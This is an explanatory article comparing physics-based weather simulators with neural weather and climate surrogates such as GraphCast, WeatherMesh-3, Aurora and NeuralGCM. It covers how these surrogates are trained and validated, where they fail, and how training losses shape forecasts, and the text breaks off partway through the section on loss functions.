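# Neural weather and climate models as stand-ins for physical simulators: how they are validated and where they fail

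## Physical simulators and the case for a learned substitute

For more than fifty years, weather services have made forecasts with computer programs that solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture for the whole atmosphere. Climate scientists use similar programs to simulate decades or centuries. Since 2022, neural networks trained on decades of reconstructed weather have also produced week-ahead forecasts from the current state of the atmosphere, in minutes or less and without solving those equations.

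A surrogate is a learned model that takes the place of a physical simulator. Climate papers often call it an emulator. Neural weather models are surrogates that forecast days to weeks ahead, and neural climate models are surrogates that simulate years to decades. European and American weather services now run neural weather models every day alongside their physics-based ones. Whether a surrogate can take a simulator's place depends on the task, and forecasting the weather is rather different from simulating the climate.

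### How a physics-based model works

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) forecasts the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on a computer. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the method to a proposal by Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes around the turn of the twentieth century. They treated forecasting as an initial value problem, in which the laws of physics determine how the atmosphere changes from its current state. These laws are the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law relating pressure to density and temperature.

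Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a real atmosphere, so a model solves them approximately on a grid. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs, has about 9 km between neighbouring grid points and 137 levels from the ground upwards. ESiWACE, a European project on computing for weather and climate models, gives 6,599,680 columns for a grid of that spacing, which makes some 904 million boxes of air. For each box the model stores the wind, temperature, humidity and a few other quantities. It then moves all of them forward by a short time step, over and over. In simplified form one step is

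x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · [ D(x(t)) + P(x(t)) ]

Here x is the complete list of stored numbers, D is the rate of change due to motions the grid can represent, and P is the contribution of everything smaller than a grid box. The time step Δt is measured in minutes, so a 15-day forecast takes thousands of steps.

Much of the difficulty is in P. The rising air in a thundercloud may be only a kilometre or two across, too narrow for a 9 km grid to resolve, yet it carries heat and water upwards and changes the flow over a whole region. Turbulence near the ground and sunlight passing through cloud raise the same problem. ECMWF's *Part IV*, the section of the IFS manual on physical processes, describes the usual solution, parametrisation, in which a formula estimates the combined effect of the small processes in a grid box from the model's large-scale values. For instance, a convection scheme takes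 the temperature and humidity of a column and returns an amount of rising air and rain.

These formulas are based partly on physics and partly on judgment, and forecasts are sensitive to them. In a history of its model, ECMWF calls a revision of the convection scheme between 2006 and 2008 a significant breakthrough in predictive skill. The same history cites comparisons at land measuring sites in which fairly simple statistical models, tested on data they had not seen, estimated the exchange of heat and moisture between ground and air better than physics-based schemes did. So a physics-based model already contains many fitted approximations, and it differs less from a learned model than the names suggest.

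### Fitting the starting state to observations

A forecast needs a starting value for every variable in every box, and instruments supply far too few. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English, Bormann and colleagues, 2026) describes millions of observations a day from satellites, aircraft, ships and buoys, whose quality drifts as sensors age and fail. Weather centres combine these observations with a recent short-range forecast, called the background, to produce the analysis, which is their best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment.

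ECMWF has done this since 1997 with a method named 4D-Var. It searches for the state x₀ at the beginning of a time window, typically some hours long, that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

J(x₀) = (x₀ − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − x_b) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ))

The term before the sum grows as x₀ departs from the background x_b. The sum grows as the model's path from x₀ departs from the observations yᵢ. Here xᵢ is the state the model reaches at time i, and Hᵢ converts that state into what the instrument would have read. B and Rᵢ describe the expected errors of the background and the observations, so more reliable observations get more weight. Because the model links x₀ to every later xᵢ, the analysis is consistent with the model's physics. It also relies on the model wherever observations are sparse.

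Sparse observations in one region can cause forecast errors far away. Bauer and colleagues show a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that put a wave pattern over Europe in the wrong place. Tracing the wave backwards led to the tropical East Pacific, which had few wind observations. A second run that nudged the model towards the analysis only in that region roughly halved the error over Europe.

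### Chaos, ensembles and climate

Better observations reduce such errors but cannot remove them, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two states that differ by less than any instrument can measure grow apart until they are no more alike than any two states from the same season. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of prediction at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather and about a month for large-scale patterns. A single forecast does not show how fast its errors are growing.

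Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, with small random changes to its physics. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 20 of 50 members predict heavy rain in a city, the forecast probability is about 40%. The spread among members indicates how far to trust any one of them. ECMWF and its American counterpart both introduced operational ensembles in 1992. The IFS ensemble now has 50 members on the 9 km grid, run four times a day out to 15 days (ECMWF, 2025), plus an unperturbed control forecast.

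For many years ECMWF also ran one separate high-resolution forecast, HRES. Studies of neural weather models usually use HRES as the physics-based baseline for single forecasts and the IFS ensemble as the baseline for probabilistic ones. An upgrade in November 2024 made HRES identical to the ensemble's control forecast (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*), and ECMWF removed the duplicate on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

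Chaos also separates weather forecasting from climate simulation. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an announcement of neural forecasts up to six weeks ahead, most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks, when the slower influence of the ocean and land surface is still weak. In a thirty-year run, the starting state hardly matters. The weather on any particular day is fictitious, and the run is useful for its statistics: average temperatures, the usual paths of storms, the frequency of heatwaves. These depend on outside conditions, above all sunlight, carbon dioxide and, for a model of the atmosphere alone, the sea surface temperature, which the user has to supply. A weather forecast therefore estimates the probability of a state given the starting state x₀, while a climate simulation estimates it given the outside conditions.

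Climate scientists trust the equations in their models partly because weather models use the same ones. Weather services score their forecasts every day against what happened around the world, but no one can yet do this for a simulation of 2080.

### Reanalysis and ERA5

A neural network learns to forecast from pairs of atmospheric states some hours apart. Raw observations make poor training data because they have gaps and the instruments keep changing. Archived analyses are complete, but a weather centre upgrades its model every year or so, and each upgrade leaves a small artificial jump in the archive.

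Reanalysis removes those jumps by running all the historical observations through one fixed assimilation system. The best-known product, ECMWF's ERA5, describes the global atmosphere hour by hour from 1940 onwards, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels. According to *DAMBench* (2025), a benchmark for learned data assimilation, ERA5's sources include satellite radiances, weather balloons, surface stations, aircraft and buoys. *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023), which introduced one of the earlier neural weather models, stresses that using the same numerical model throughout keeps the data consistent over several decades. The observing instruments did change over time, and many groups use only data from 1979 onwards. Even so, the 39 years from 1979 to 2017 contain about 340,000 complete hourly snapshots.

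ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based model, the version of the IFS that ECMWF ran in 2016, so a network trained on ERA5 inherits that model's coarse grid and some of its errors. ERA5 also uses observations made after the time it describes. Its observation window for midnight UTC extends nine hours into the future, compared with three hours for the live analysis, according to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for learned weather models. A forecast that starts from ERA5 therefore uses information that no forecaster would have had at the time.

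ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announces a replacement for ERA5 with a 14 km grid and an ocean component. The first data, covering 2007 onwards, are due towards the end of 2027.

### Speed and cost

Physics-based forecasts have gained about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. This progress has required, among other things, more computing. By ECMWF's count, the number of values in its forecasts at any one time has grown from fewer than a million to 452 billion. Halving the distance between grid points gives four times as many columns and requires roughly twice as many time steps, so each halving takes about eight times as much computing.

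A trained network avoids most of this. It steps forward about six hours at a time, while the IFS steps forward minutes at a time, and each step is a fixed sequence of multiplications that graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. ECMWF says its operational neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, produces forecasts over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. According to ECMWF's guide for forecasters, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast needs a single GPU and less than a minute.

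The two models in this comparison run at different resolutions. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) gives about 30 km for the neural model and 9 km for the IFS. By the rule of thumb above, a 9 km model needs nearly forty times the computation of the same model at 30 km, which would account for a good part of the factor of 1,000.

Figures from the US weather agency NOAA show the effect. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that NOAA's single neural forecast, at 0.25° (about 28 km), needs 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based forecast at 13 km. The neural ensemble needs about 9% of the computing of the physics-based ensemble at the same resolution. This elevenfold saving is still large, but far smaller than the three-hundredfold saving that made the headlines.

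NOAA's percentages leave out the computing used for training, as TechSpot reported. For Pangu-Weather, an early model from Huawei, *WeatherBench 2* lists a training time of 16 days on 192 GPUs, or about 3,000 GPU-days, after which a forecast takes several seconds on one GPU. A weather service that issues forecasts all day for years quickly saves more computing than the training used, but a research group that trains a model for a handful of experiments may not.

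AIFS ENS produces a forecast quickly, but it still starts from the physics-based analysis, so it has to wait for the observations to arrive and for 4D-Var to finish.

The most obvious of several benefits that this speed gives weather services and researchers is larger ensembles. An ensemble of 50 members has only about a 40% chance of containing an outcome whose probability is 1% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39), whereas 1,000 members will contain it about ten times on average, enough for a usable estimate. Google advertises hundreds of scenarios per forecast for *WeatherNext 2* (2025). However, larger ensembles can still score worse overall. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites very large neural ensembles that reproduced ECMWF's index of extreme weather with similar reliability but trailed the IFS ensemble by 12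 to 18 hours of lead time on overall scores.

Frequent updating is newer, and it depends on bypassing the analysis as well as the forecast model. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports a six-hour data lag for physics-based systems; WeatherNext 3 takes in live satellite images and issues a new forecast every hour. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that goes further and uses no analysis or reanalysis, either in training or when forecasting. It can issue forecasts within minutes of the latest observations, and its designers see no fundamental obstacle to half-hourly updates.

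Experiments that take little computation matter most to climate science, where a single question can require hundreds of simulated years. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, lists tuning models, filling gaps between emission scenarios, and attribution as uses for them. Attribution estimates how far warming has changed the odds of a given event, so it needs many runs with and without the warming.

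### What a surrogate learns from, and how to check it

For these climate uses, the source of the training data matters a great deal. Some surrogates learn from the output of a physics-based model, so anyone who doubts such a surrogate's answer for, say, an ocean 2 °C warmer can run the original simulator with that ocean and compare. Gavin credits much of the success of emulation to this check, because it lets researchers judge how much confidence to place in the result. However, the check only measures agreement with the simulator, which may be wrong about the real atmosphere.

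Other surrogates, including most neural weather models, learn from ERA5, which is closer to the real atmosphere than a simulator's output. Their predictions for the recent past can be checked against observations, but their predictions for a future climate cannot. Running the IFS in a warmer climate would give a second estimate but not a reference equivalent to ERA5, because observations pulled every hour of ERA5 away from what the IFS would have produced by itself. In *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a set of interviews for the website Carbon Brief, Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office notes that useful climate projections concern conditions outside the observational record. He prefers emulating or speeding up existing climate models to relying on data alone.

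This difficulty is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. In weather forecasting, a clear example is a heatwave hotter than any its region had in the training years. The network then has to extrapolate, and Messori and colleagues find that physics-based models still perform better on such records.

The climate case is a simulation in which the whole ocean surface is a few degrees warmer, a condition absent from ERA5. According to Gavin, a project comparing ERA5-trained emulators of the atmosphere is finding that their responses to this warming vary widely and are mostly unreliable. Gavin's explanation is that tomorrow's air is usually much like today's in the training data, so a network can score well by relying on this similarity and continues to do so when a suddenly warmer ocean should heat the air above it.

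Physics-based models share part of the problem. Their equations of motion hold at any temperature, but their developers adjusted the parametrisations of cloud and convection to the present climate.

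## How a neural model represents the atmosphere and steps it forward

A physics-based model represents the atmosphere as winds, temperatures and humidities throughout the forecast. A neural model starts and ends with the same quantities, but in between it computes with numbers that have no units or names. The model learns this representation during training, and researchers call it the latent space. GraphCast converts back to physical quantities after every six forecast hours, while other models take many steps in the latent space before doing so.

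### One six-hour step in GraphCast

*GraphCast* (2022) describes a Google DeepMind network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. A single snapshot gives the position of a front, and the change between the two snapshots gives the front's speed and direction.

The physical grid has a spacing of 0.25°, with 721 latitudes and 1,440 longitudes, or 1,038,240 points. Each point has 227 values. Five belong to the surface: temperature, two components of wind, sea-level pressure and rainfall. The others are six quantities (temperature, humidity, three components of wind and the height of the pressure surface) at 37 pressure levels, and 5 + 6 × 37 = 227. One state of the atmosphere therefore holds

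721 × 1,440 × 227 = 235,680,480 numbers.

The network receives 474 numbers per grid point. Two atmospheric states account for 454 of them. The other 20 are known in advance, such as incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, the height of the ground, and whether the point is land or sea.

**Encoder.** A latitude-longitude grid is a poor place to compute, since its points crowd together towards the poles. GraphCast moves the information to a mesh with nearly even spacing. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, and pushing the new corners out to the sphere gives 10 × 4⁶ + 2 = 40,962 nodes, roughly 120 km apart. A small network turns the 474 inputs at each grid point into a vector of 512 numbers. Each mesh node then combines the vectors of the grid points around it into a 512-number vector of its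 own. The nodes together hold

40,962 × 512 = 20,972,544 numbers,

about one eleventh of a single atmospheric state.

**Processor.** The nodes now exchange information in 16 rounds of message passing. Write vⱼ for the vector at node j and eᵢⱼ for a vector that belongs to the line from node i to node j. One round computes

dᵢⱼ = f(eᵢⱼ, vᵢ, vⱼ)

vⱼ ← vⱼ + g(vⱼ, Σᵢ dᵢⱼ)

eᵢⱼ ← eᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ

Here f and g are small neural networks, the same everywhere on the globe but different in each round. f computes a message from the nodes at the two ends of a line, and g updates a node from the sum of its incoming messages.

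If the lines joined only neighbouring nodes, 16 rounds would carry an influence about 1,900 km (16 × 120 km). The fastest pressure waves in the atmosphere travel about 7,000 km in six hours. GraphCast therefore also keeps the lines of all the coarser meshes, including the edges of the original icosahedron, which are about 7,000 km long. Counting each line in both directions gives 327,660 connections. A physics-based model gets the same reach by taking many short steps, with each box of air mainly affecting its neighbours during a step.

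**Decoder.** Each grid point collects the vectors of the three mesh nodes at the corners of the triangle around it, combines them with its own vector from the encoder, and produces 227 numbers. These are the change over six hours, which GraphCast adds to the latest state:

x̂(t + 6 h) = x(t) + G(x(t), x(t − 6 h))

If G returned only zeros, the forecast would be that nothing changes.

The design doesn't force the network to compress the atmosphere into the 21 million numbers on the mesh nodes. The mesh connections also carry 512 numbers each, another 168 million in total, and the vectors that go straight from the encoder to the decoder at the grid points hold 532 million, more than twice the size of the state itself. Fine detail can travel along that direct path, or remain in x(t), without passing through the mesh. The mesh is where distant places affect one another. MacMillan and Ouellette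 (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, analyze the node vectors to find out what they represent. They put the whole network at 36.7 million parameters, the numbers that training sets.

**Rollout.** One step reaches six hours. For the next step GraphCast feeds its own output back in as the current state:

x̂(t + 12 h) = x̂(t + 6 h) + G(x̂(t + 6 h), x(t))

A ten-day forecast takes forty of these steps and runs in under a minute. From the third step on, both inputs are predictions, so they contain the network's own errors. Training on sequences of several steps reduces this problem, but it has side effects that depend on the training objective.

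At the end of each six-hour step, GraphCast discards its latent values and passes on only the 227 physical values at each grid point, which don't include soil moisture, snow or cloud. The network may infer something about the soil from two successive temperature fields, but it can't store the result and must infer it again at the next step. A physics-based model carries slowly changing quantities such as soil moisture from step to step.

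### Many steps before decoding

WeatherMesh-3, from the company WindBorne Systems, runs the whole forecast in latent space (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Its encoder maps a single state on the 0.25° grid to a latent grid with 2° spacing, where each position represents an 8 × 8 block of the original points. One processor moves the latent state forward by six hours and another by one hour. The model applies them repeatedly and decodes once, at the end. A 44-hour forecast uses the six-hour processor seven times and the one-hour processor twice.

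With E for the encoder, P for the processor and D for the decoder, an ordinary rollout of n steps computes D(P(E(·))) n times over. The latent rollout computes

x̂(t + 6n h) = D(P(P(…P(E(x(t)))…))), with P applied n times.

Du and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the forecast in latent space between steps. It avoids the computation and error that repeated encoding and decoding would add. It lets a single model combine steps of different lengths. It also lets any encoder that writes to the shared latent space feed the same processor. So after training the model on ERA5, they could put it into live operation by replacing the encoder with two new ones, which take in the European and American live analyses. A 14-day forecast takes 12 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

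The model can skip the decoder between steps only if the processor can take its own output as input, which it has to be trained to do. Du and colleagues first trained the six-hour processor on targets up to 12 hours ahead, then extended the range in stages to 120 hours, or 20 successive calls. The early training also included a zero-hour target, for which the model encodes a state and decodes it without stepping forward. This pushes the encoder to keep the information the decoder needs. For the one-hour processor, they froze the encoder and decoder so that it had to learn to work in the existing latent space.

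A 14-day forecast needs 56 calls, nearly three times as many as the longest training sequence. WeatherMesh-3 does relatively worse at 14 days against ECMWF's AIFS, which rolls out in physical variables, but many other differences between the two models could explain that. The published scores are for the finished system, so they don't isolate what latent rollout contributes. Latent rollout also makes intermediate states harder to check. In GraphCast, every intermediate state is a weather map that anyone can check for impossible values. In WeatherMesh-3, the user has to run the decoder to get a map, and the rest of the forecast doesn't use it.

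### Generating weather in a compressed space

GraphCast and WeatherMesh-3 produce one forecast for each starting state. A diffusion model can produce many different forecasts from the same starting state, which suits a chaotic atmosphere. In training, a network learns to recover the true next state from a copy mixed with a known amount of random noise, using the current state as a guide. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Different starting noise leads to different, equally possible forecasts.

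The drawback is the amount of computation, because every stage needs a full pass through the network. GenCast, the model in Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, does all of this computation and generates the fields directly on the physical grid. Latent diffusion avoids most of it by first compressing the fields with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a state into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the state from them. The diffusion model works only on the smaller set. Unlike GraphCast's mesh, this latent space is a true bottleneck, so anything the encoder leaves out is lost unless the decoder can supply it from elsewhere.

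Monthly Diffusion, a climate model from the University of Maryland, is small enough to follow in full. *Monthly Diffusion v0.9* (Hall and Molina, 2026) represents one month's average atmosphere as 42 fields on a 1.5° grid of 121 × 240 points, or 1,219,680 numbers. The encoder maps these to 32 values at each point of a 40 × 80 latent grid, or 102,400 numbers. This is about a twelvefold reduction, though Hall and Molina give approximately 11. Each latent point covers a block of about 4.5° and has 32 values that encode about 380 of the original numbers.

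A step of one month then goes as follows. The encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for every latent number, and the model draws a random sample z from that range. The predictor, which is the diffusion model, starts from noise and needs 15 denoising stages to produce the latent means for the next month. As guides it has z, the sea surface temperature, the sea ice and the time of year. Its training examples are mixtures of the form

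yₖ = √ᾱₖ · y₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

where y₀ is the true latent state of the next month, ε is random noise, and ᾱₖ falls towards zero as the stage number k rises, so that the last mixtures are almost pure noise. The predicted latent state goes straight back into the predictor for the month after, as in WeatherMesh-3, and the decoder turns it into maps.

Most latent diffusion models are trained in two stages, first the autoencoder and then the diffusion model. Hall and Molina trained all three of their networks together because they reasoned that, with little data, the encoder should also learn a latent space in which the next month is easy to predict. Averaging thirty years of ERA5 by month left them 360 training examples. The three networks have 4.7 million parameters in total and train in about half an hour on one GPU. A 46-year simulation takes 555 monthly steps, while a model with six-hour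 steps would need more than 67,000.

Decoding can lose fine detail that the latent numbers don't determine. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by returning the average of all the detailed fields that would fit those numbers, and that average is smooth. Monthly Diffusion does worst over mountains, where temperature and rain change sharply within one latent block. The decoder could have recovered much of this pattern from a fixed map of the terrain, but only the encoder receives such maps, which Hall and Molina offer as a possible explanation. They also found that the model's natural variations are weaker than in ERA5, and that all the maps they examined contain a small-scale ripple, which they trace to the wave-based mathematics of the networks. How much of these errors comes from the compression is unknown, because there is no uncompressed version of the model to compare.

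### How much compression costs

Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Latent Space*, ran the comparison that Monthly Diffusion lacks, on simulated fluids. They chose three systems:

- shock waves colliding in a gas without friction, which follows the Euler equations, on a 512 × 512 grid with 5 values per point;
- Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above breaks into rising and sinking plumes, on a 512 × 128 grid with 4 values per point;
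- the turbulent gas between stars, which cools and collapses under gravity, on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid with 6 values per point.

For each system, they trained three autoencoders that differed only in how many numbers each latent position could hold (64, 16 or 4). For the shock waves, this gives compression rates of 80, 320 and 1,280. At the highest rate, 1,024 numbers represent 1.3 million. On top of each autoencoder, they trained both a diffusion model and a deterministic network of the same architecture. For the first two systems only, they also trained a larger deterministic network directly on the grid as an uncompressed baseline. They then rolled out every model on 64 test simulations, with 16 samples each.

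The score is the RMSE divided by the natural variation of the field. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than replacing the field with its average. The table compares the error of the autoencoder alone, which compresses a true state and restores it, with the error of the latent diffusion forecasts. "Early" means the first 20 steps for the first two systems and the first 10 for interstellar gas. "Late" means steps 61–100 for the first system, 61–180 for the second and 21–50 for interstellar gas.

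| System | Compression | Autoencoder, early | Forecast, early | Autoencoder, late | Forecast, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock waves | 80× | 0.011 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.395 |
| | 320× | 0.023 | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.371 |
| | 1,280× | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.400 |
| Convection | 64× | 0.023 | 0.171 | 0.019 | 0.704 |
| | 256× | 0.039 | 0.141 | 0.042 | 0.683 |
| | 1,024× | 0.070 | 0.146 | 0.092 | 0.670 |
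| Interstellar gas | 48× | 0.151 | 0.296 | 0.129 | 0.673 |
| | 192× | 0.229 | 0.342 | 0.189 | 0.665 |
| | 768× | 0.338 | 0.425 | 0.276 | 0.694 |

Late in the simulations, compression hardly affects forecast accuracy. For shock waves, the autoencoder's error grows sevenfold from the lowest to the highest compression rate, while the forecast error stays at about 0.4. For convection, the forecasts improve slightly with more compression. Rozet and colleagues suggest that compression removes small patterns that would otherwise interfere with prediction.

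Compression does more harm at early forecast steps than at late ones. For interstellar gas, the early forecast error rises by more than 40% from the lowest compression rate to the highest, and at 768× most of that error is already present in the autoencoder's reconstruction. Chaos accounts for the difference. Once a forecast has drifted far from the truth, some blurring adds little to its error, but while the forecast is still good, blurring is a large part of its error. If the atmosphere behaves the same way, latent compression would do most harm in forecasts for the next day or two, where errors are small, and much less in forecasts for the second week.

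Compression degrades fine detail at every forecast range. Rozet and colleagues also compared how much the fields vary at large, medium and small scales. Late in the shock-wave forecasts, the relative error at large scales is about 0.16 at every compression level. At the smallest scales it rises from 0.18 at 80× compression to 0.57 at 1,280×, where the autoencoder alone has an error of 0.58. The diffusion model cannot restore detail that the decoder cannot produce. This matters for weather because the heaviest rain and strongest winds often cover small areas.

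The accuracy table contains no diffusion model that works on the uncompressed grid, so "better than uncompressed" means better than a deterministic network. In the shock waves, the deterministic latent networks also beat that baseline, with late errors of about 0.5 to 0.6 against 1.1, so the latent space seems to help there. In convection, the deterministic latent networks have errors between 0.90 and 0.97 and the uncompressed network has 0.92, so nearly all the gain comes from diffusion.

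The main argument for latent diffusion is its speed. For shock waves, generating one state takes 84 milliseconds in the latent space, including decoding, compared with about a second for diffusion on the full grid and on the order of ten seconds for the original simulator. Training also took less compute, about 56 GPU-days for the autoencoder and latent model together, compared with 160 for the uncompressed network.

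Rozet and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other fluids but are cautious about extending them to other fields, such as chemistry. The atmosphere is a fluid, but none of their three test systems has rain, mountains or a rotating planet. They also warn that compressing a dataset in effect makes it smaller. The spread among their samples shrank a little as compression rose, which may be a sign that the models had begun to memorise their training data. Their datasets held between 1,750 and 10,000 whole simulations, and the 360 months of data used for Monthly Diffusion are very few by comparison.

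### Aurora and broad pretraining

Researchers can train a model that needs a lot of data partly on data from related tasks. Aurora, from Microsoft Research, is the largest such model described here so far, with 1.3 billion parameters. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) call it a foundation model in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, which *Nature* published in 2025. The term comes from language and image models and means a network that gets one long, general training and then a short, specific one for each use.

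In the general phase, called pretraining, Aurora learned to predict the next six hours on more than a million hours of data, about three times the hourly ERA5 record from 1979 to 2017. This took about two and a half weeks on 32 GPUs. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of neural models during the South Asian monsoon, lists the sources: ERA5 and an American reanalysis, live forecasts and ensembles from the European and American centres, climate simulations, and data on air pollution. Much of this data comes from physics-based models and contains their errors, but Bodnar and colleagues found that each added dataset improved the results on held-out data, most of all for extreme values. Making the network ten times larger reduced its error by about 6%.

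Such a mixture is possible only because Aurora's encoder accepts datasets with different variables, pressure levels and grid spacings. It cuts each field into square patches and converts each patch into a vector, using a separate small conversion for each variable. At each pressure level, it adds up the vectors of the different variables and attaches a label for the pressure. An attention module, which computes weighted combinations, then reduces any number of pressure levels to three latent levels, and another label records the area each patch covers. The large central part of the network, which steps the latent state forward, therefore receives all datasets in a common form. The decoder reverses the procedure for whichever variables and levels the user wants. Like GraphCast, Aurora takes two past states as input and returns to physical variables after every step.

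The task-specific phase of training is called fine-tuning. To forecast nitrogen dioxide, for example, the developers add conversions for the new variable at the model's input and output, then continue training from the pretrained weights. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) summarises how Aurora was fine-tuned for air pollution, first on short lead times and then on long rollouts with low-rank adaptation. This technique leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction AB, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries.

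Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora to forecast air pollution at 0.4°, ocean waves at 0.25°, tropical cyclone tracks, and weather at 0.1°. Each task took a small team four to eight weeks. The data they used for these tasks cover short periods, with the European air-quality analyses starting in October 2017 and the wave data and 0.1° weather analyses in 2016.

The clearest evidence that pretraining helps comes from comparing the pretrained Aurora model with one trained from scratch on the same task. Pretrained Aurora was better on every air pollution target, by 54% on average, and better on 0.1° weather by 25% on average. Comparisons with existing forecast systems don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because they also reflect everything else about the model. In a test of about six months, Aurora matched or beat the European air-quality system on 74% of targets, but it was less accurate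 on twelve-hour forecasts of all the gases in the lower atmosphere, which is the air people breathe.

*MAUSAM* distinguishes Aurora from other neural weather models by its ability to learn other tasks. The distinction is blurry, since WeatherMesh-3 was also pretrained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on live analyses. Aurora stands out because its fine-tuning added variables that weather models don't normally carry, including some that don't exist everywhere, such as wave height. But its new tasks all use data from the recent past, so a gain on a few years of pollution data gives no reason to expect that Aurora would be right about a warmer planet.

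### NeuralGCM and the equations of motion

The models so far replace the whole simulator. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, replaces only a part of it. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024) keeps D, the rate of change due to motions that the grid can represent, and puts a neural network N in place of the parametrisations P:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · [ D(x(t)) + N(x(t)) ]

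A conventional solver still computes D. The network works on one vertical column of air at a time, as parametrisations do. It takes the column's temperature, wind and moisture, along with the sunlight and some information about the surface, and returns rates of change.

The state x always consists of physical variables. The network N computes latent values internally, but they are discarded after each call and can affect the forecast only through a rate of heating, moistening or acceleration. The equations then determine how wind carries the extra heat or moisture downstream, regardless of what the network has learned.

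Google trained NeuralGCM's network while it was coupled to the solver. Earlier hybrid models often fitted a network to examples of P separately and then put it into the simulator, where small errors could build up until the run failed. NeuralGCM's solver is differentiable, so the training procedure can run the model forward for hours or days, compare the result with ERA5, and trace the error back through every time step to the network's parameters. N therefore learns rates of change that work together with D over many steps, including corrections for the solver's own errors on a coarse grid. Because of these corrections, N isn't purely a model of clouds and turbulence and can't be expected to work with a different solver.

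When a network can add or remove water in each column, the model needs a way to work out how much rain falls. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight neural and hybrid climate models, describes how the current version does this. The change in a column's water gives the difference between precipitation and evaporation. A separate learned component estimates the evaporation, and adding the two gives the precipitation. If the sum is negative, the model sets precipitation to zero and adjusts the evaporation so that the water budget still closes. GraphCast instead predicts rainfall as one of its 227 values, and nothing in its design ties that value to the moisture in the air above.

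The version that Henn and colleagues tested has 32 vertical levels and a grid spacing of 2.8°, or about 310 km at the equator. One variant adds a learned component that uses a finer terrain map to sharpen the output to 1°, but the simulation still runs on the coarse grid. The solver needs steps far shorter than GraphCast's six hours to remain stable, and a coarse grid reduces the computation those steps require. Grid spacing also affects which processes D can represent and which are left to N. At 9 km the equations can represent a hurricane and most of its inner structure, but at 310 km the storm's whole core fits inside one grid box, so only the network can account for it.

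## What the training objective rewards

Training minimizes a single number, the loss, averaged over the training examples. GraphCast's loss is a weighted squared difference between the forecast and ERA5, and most first-generation neural weather models used the same loss or a similar one. The choice of loss matters most when the starting state leaves several outcomes possible, as it does for almost any forecast beyond a day or two. The loss then determines which single forecast the network learns to give, largely regardless of its architecture.

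### Squared error and the average outcome

Let y be the wind speed at some place five days from now, and let f be a single forecast of it. The average squared error of f is

E[(f − y)²] = Var(y) + (f − E[y])²

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes given the starting state. Var(y) measures how much those outcomes differ, and it does not depend on the forecast. The second term is zero only when f equals E[y], the conditional mean. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes.

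The best forecast depends on the loss function. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the median is the best forecast under absolute error, and uses a simulated asset price to illustrate the trouble this can cause. A statistician who knows how the price behaves forecasts its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has a much lower average squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97). Gneiting concludes that comparing forecasters means little unless they know beforehand which score, or which property of the distribution, they should aim for.

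The mean of the possible weather outcomes can be a state that will not occur. Suppose a storm will be at either site A or site B, with equal probability. The wind is 30 m/s at the site with the storm and 10 m/s at the other. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, added over the two sites.

| Forecast | Storm turns out to be at A | Storm turns out to be at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
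| 20 m/s at both sites | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Storm at A (30 at A, 10 at B) | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| No storm (10 at both) | 400 | 400 | 400 |

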